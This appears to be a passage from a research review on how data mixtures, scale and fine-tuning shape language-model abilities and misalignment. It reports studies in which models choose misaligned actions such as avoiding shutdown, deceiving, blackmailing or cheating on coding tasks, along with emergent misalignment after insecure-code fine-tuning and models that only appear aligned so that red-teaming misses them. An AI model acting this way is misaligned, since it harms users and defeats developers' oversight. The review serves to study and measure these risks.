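Models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities, because the loss is an average. Suppose half of the held-out text is chemistry and half is fiction. A model with a loss of 2.5 on chemistry and 3.5 on fiction has the same average as a model with these losses reversed, but it is much better at chemistry. Models trained on the same mixture tend to learn the same common patterns first, so at a given average loss they have probably made similar trade-offs. Training on a different mixture favours different trade-offs. The choice of held-out text also matters.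 In a 2025 analysis, Lourie and colleagues compared two training corpora on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. Which corpus appeared better depended on whether they measured the loss on web text or code.

Developers often change the data mixture partway through large production runs, as happened with OLMo-3 just before its jump in capitulation. In those cases, the loss of a small model trained on a fixed mixture is a poor predictor of what the large model can do.

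Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on a claim of equal abilities that goes further than the measurements, even with the same data. Mayilvahanan's group measured the loss on correct answers, which ignores the probabilities of the wrong ones. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 30 percent will choose it if the most probable wrong option has 25 percent, but not if that option has 40 percent, although the loss is 1.2 nats in both cases. The correspondence also concerns averages over many questions, and the PolyPythia seeds often disagreed on individual questions despite similar overall scores.

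### Forecasting from models that score zero

If every small model scores zero on a test, there is no trend to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey et al., 2026) gets around this by giving the models help. A model sees a worked solution with the end cut off or random words masked, or a stronger model influences its choice of each token. Even small models then score above zero, and their scores rise smoothly with the amount of help.

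They fit one law to compute and help together. Above a floor, accuracy depends on

β₁C + β₂H

where C is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute, H is the amount of help, and β₁ and β₂ are fitted constants. Help and compute therefore trade at a fixed rate. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 8, showing a quarter of the solution would be worth as much as ten times the compute. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a model without help.

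The best test used Delphi, a public series of models built with the same recipe at twelve compute budgets. Without hints, the models scored near zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, until about 10²² operations. Van Adrichem's group fitted their law to models with at most 10²⁰ operations and predicted the accuracy of a model with 10²³. The forecast was within 3 points of the true accuracy, 25.9 percent. A standard law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and including models up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12. Across several model families and tests, using hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

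This makes the second premise more plausible for some abilities, but the evidence is limited. There was only one Delphi model at the largest budget, so nobody knows how much its score depends on the seed. The main comparison also left out combinations in which every model scored zero without help, so it can't show how often the method predicts an ability that doesn't appear. Hints also require a worked solution or a stronger model. A mathematics problem has a solution to reveal, but there is no obvious equivalent for a tendency such as deceiving users.

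### How far the maps are from production runs

Published sweeps are much smaller than the runs they are meant to inform. Apertus 8B, an open model, was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. That is 75 times as many as in the longest runs by Ardalani and colleagues, and 150 times as many as in the runs Li and colleagues used to test their formulas. By the 6ND formula, pretraining Apertus 8B took about 1,200 times as much compute as each of Li's test runs.

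Suppose the token count at which a skill appears is proportional to a power of the model size, and the exponent estimated from small models is 0.3, give or take 0.1. If the skill appears at 6 billion tokens in a model with 100 million parameters, the forecast for a model with 8 billion parameters is 22 billion tokens, with a range from 14 to 35 billion. A developer could test throughout that range. The greater danger is that the power law stops applying, for instance because the larger run uses a different batch size or mix of text.

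Outsiders often lack the information to place a commercial model on a map of training regimes. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a 2026 OpenAI report on experiments with the company's own model, describes the model only as similar in size to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The report gives the number of tokens in the added documents, but not the parameter count, pretraining token budget, data mix, learning rate or batch size, which are the axes of the maps in this field. Only the developer can check a published boundary against the model's training runs.

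### Behaviour that nobody measured

If nobody measured whether the models in a sweep mislead users, a run that produced a misleading model gets the same label on the map as one that didn't. Adding learning rates or seeds without that measurement can't separate them. Researchers who keep the checkpoints can test them later for behaviour that nobody thought to measure during the sweep.

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, tried to detect changes without choosing a behaviour first. They sample text from neighbouring checkpoints and ask how well an ideal observer could tell which side of a possible break each sample came from. If P and Q are the probabilities of a text before and after the break, their main measure is equal to

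½ · Σ (P − Q)²/(P + Q)

summed over all possible texts. It is 0 when the two sides are identical and 1 when they have no text in common. Suppose the model can only answer "true" or "false". If the chance of "true" goes from 90 to 10 percent, the measure is 0.64. If it goes from 50 to 55 percent, the measure is 0.0025. The researcher doesn't need to know which answer is right.

The first test of the method used a change whose position was already known. Models were asked whether a number was larger than 42, with the number varied across prompts. The measure peaked at 42 for two models trained to follow instructions but stayed flat for models with only pretraining. When the prompt was a bare number, the Pythia models had an unexpected peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because the tokenizer uses one token for numbers just below 2021 and two from there on. The method can therefore find changes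 nobody was looking for, but these can turn out to be trivial.

When Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart were compared on seven very short prompts, such as "I" and "?", the measure peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. These peaks came from single odd checkpoints, where the output changed sharply and then returned almost to what it had been, so the model had not entered a new regime. Comparing groups of six checkpoints on each side reduced the effect of these outliers, but a peak remained around step 80,000. One layer's weights changed rapidly at about the same time, but the connection is unproven.

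The method doesn't require a measure of each behaviour, but its results depend on the prompts. Different prompts gave peaks at different times, and the samples were only ten tokens long. If a model misleads users only when it has something to gain, prompts like "?" will not show it. Researchers must also work out what changed at a peak and whether it matters. Even so, they could use this kind of comparison to choose which checkpoints to examine closely, and could run it over thousands of varied prompts without a scoring rule for each.

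Behavioural tests may also fail to detect a model that only appears to share its developers' aims, even if testers use more prompts. Barez and colleagues warn that standard methods, including *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, are not robust against such a model.

### How text about AI changes later behaviour

The mix of training text can affect a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model had ordinary web text, and another had most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, they added synthetic stories, articles and lectures in which an AI behaves badly or well in a high-stakes situation. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text.

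Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them *misaligned*, meaning contrary to what the developers intend, such as avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions, but nobody wrote documents for the second group:

| Training text | Misaligned choices, first group | Misaligned choices, second group |
|---|---|---|
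| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 40 to 6 percent is the most important result, because the model can't have produced it by recalling documents about the same situations. The increase from 45 to 51 percent is much less convincing. Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so both models may have had little preference.

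All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on documents about aligned AI. That advantage from pretraining persisted, but other differences did not. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI was more misaligned than the ordinary-text model at the end of pretraining but less misaligned after the later training, so the pretraining results would have wrongly predicted the final order of the two.

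The timing of the aligned documents mattered less than one might expect. After post-training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2 percent of the time when 500 million tokens of the documents were added at the very end of base training, and 13.2 percent when they were present throughout. The experiment compared too few amounts of added text to determine whether the effect has a threshold.

Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition because each took about 20,000 processor-hours. Their error bars show variation between eight ways of wording the prompt, not between seeds. They also didn't use reinforcement learning, which many commercial models now go through, or test how a model acts over many steps.

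OpenAI filled some of these gaps. It trained one copy of a pretrained model on 340 million tokens of Tice's documents about aligned AI, trained another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and left a third unchanged. It then gave all three supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

On Tice's own questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. On most of the conversation tests, which covered topics such as deception, blackmail and harmful advice, the two kinds of document gave similar results. Both models did at least as well as the untreated one. On tests where the model acted as an agent, for example by writing code for a problem it could solve only by cheating, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. Reinforcement learning affected results on the conversation and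 agent tests more than the documents did.

In both experiments, documents about AI changed models' answers to questions that resembled the documents. OpenAI's results suggest that the effect fades in more realistic situations, but OpenAI calls them preliminary, and it trained one model per condition and added the documents only after pretraining. It suggests that any discussion of misalignment, good or bad, may make the subject more salient to a model. If so, a map based on multiple-choice questions could show a clear boundary that reveals little about how an assistant behaves in real use.

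### Abrupt changes in narrow fine-tuning

Later training can also introduce misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Turner and colleagues later produced the effect with a very small change to a model and reported a sharp transition. Turner's group kept the original weights fixed and trained only an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights.

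Rao's group repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice. To find a transition, they followed the path of the adapter's weights, v, and computed the cosine of the angle between

v(t + 5) − v(t) and v(t − 5) − v(t)

at each step t. The cosine is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line, 0 at a right-angled turn and +1 if they double back. It spiked at about step 200. But the spike did not line up with the rise in harmful answers, and no similar spike appeared when they later trained the model on safe advice and then on risky advice again. In this model, the turn in the weights was not a reliable sign of misalignment.

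Rao's group also found that an apparently lasting change of regime depended on answer length. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure the model of misalignment, and it then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the group made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again after more risky training. The study covers one model, so it shows that the earlier transition may not be general, but it doesn't rule out that the transition occurred.

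Fine-tuning is short enough that a developer can test the model many times during training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested several large models this way as they learned to write insecure code over 40 steps. On average, a model had learned 93 percent of the task before the broader misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases where it appeared, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 percent of the task performance. The last safe checkpoint was step 8 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and step 24 for Qwen3-235B, so a stopping point found with one model can be too late for another. Early stopping also requires a test for the misalignment.

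Changing the learning schedule seems to help less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. However, they could use a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This worked even with activity from the version that had only been pretrained. Some of what later training brings out may therefore be measurable before it is visible in the model's behaviour.

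Tice's group tested whether pretraining on their documents about aligned AI protected models against emergent misalignment, and found no benefit. A model can therefore do well on every alignment question at the end of pretraining and still become misaligned after a short fine-tuning run on the wrong data.
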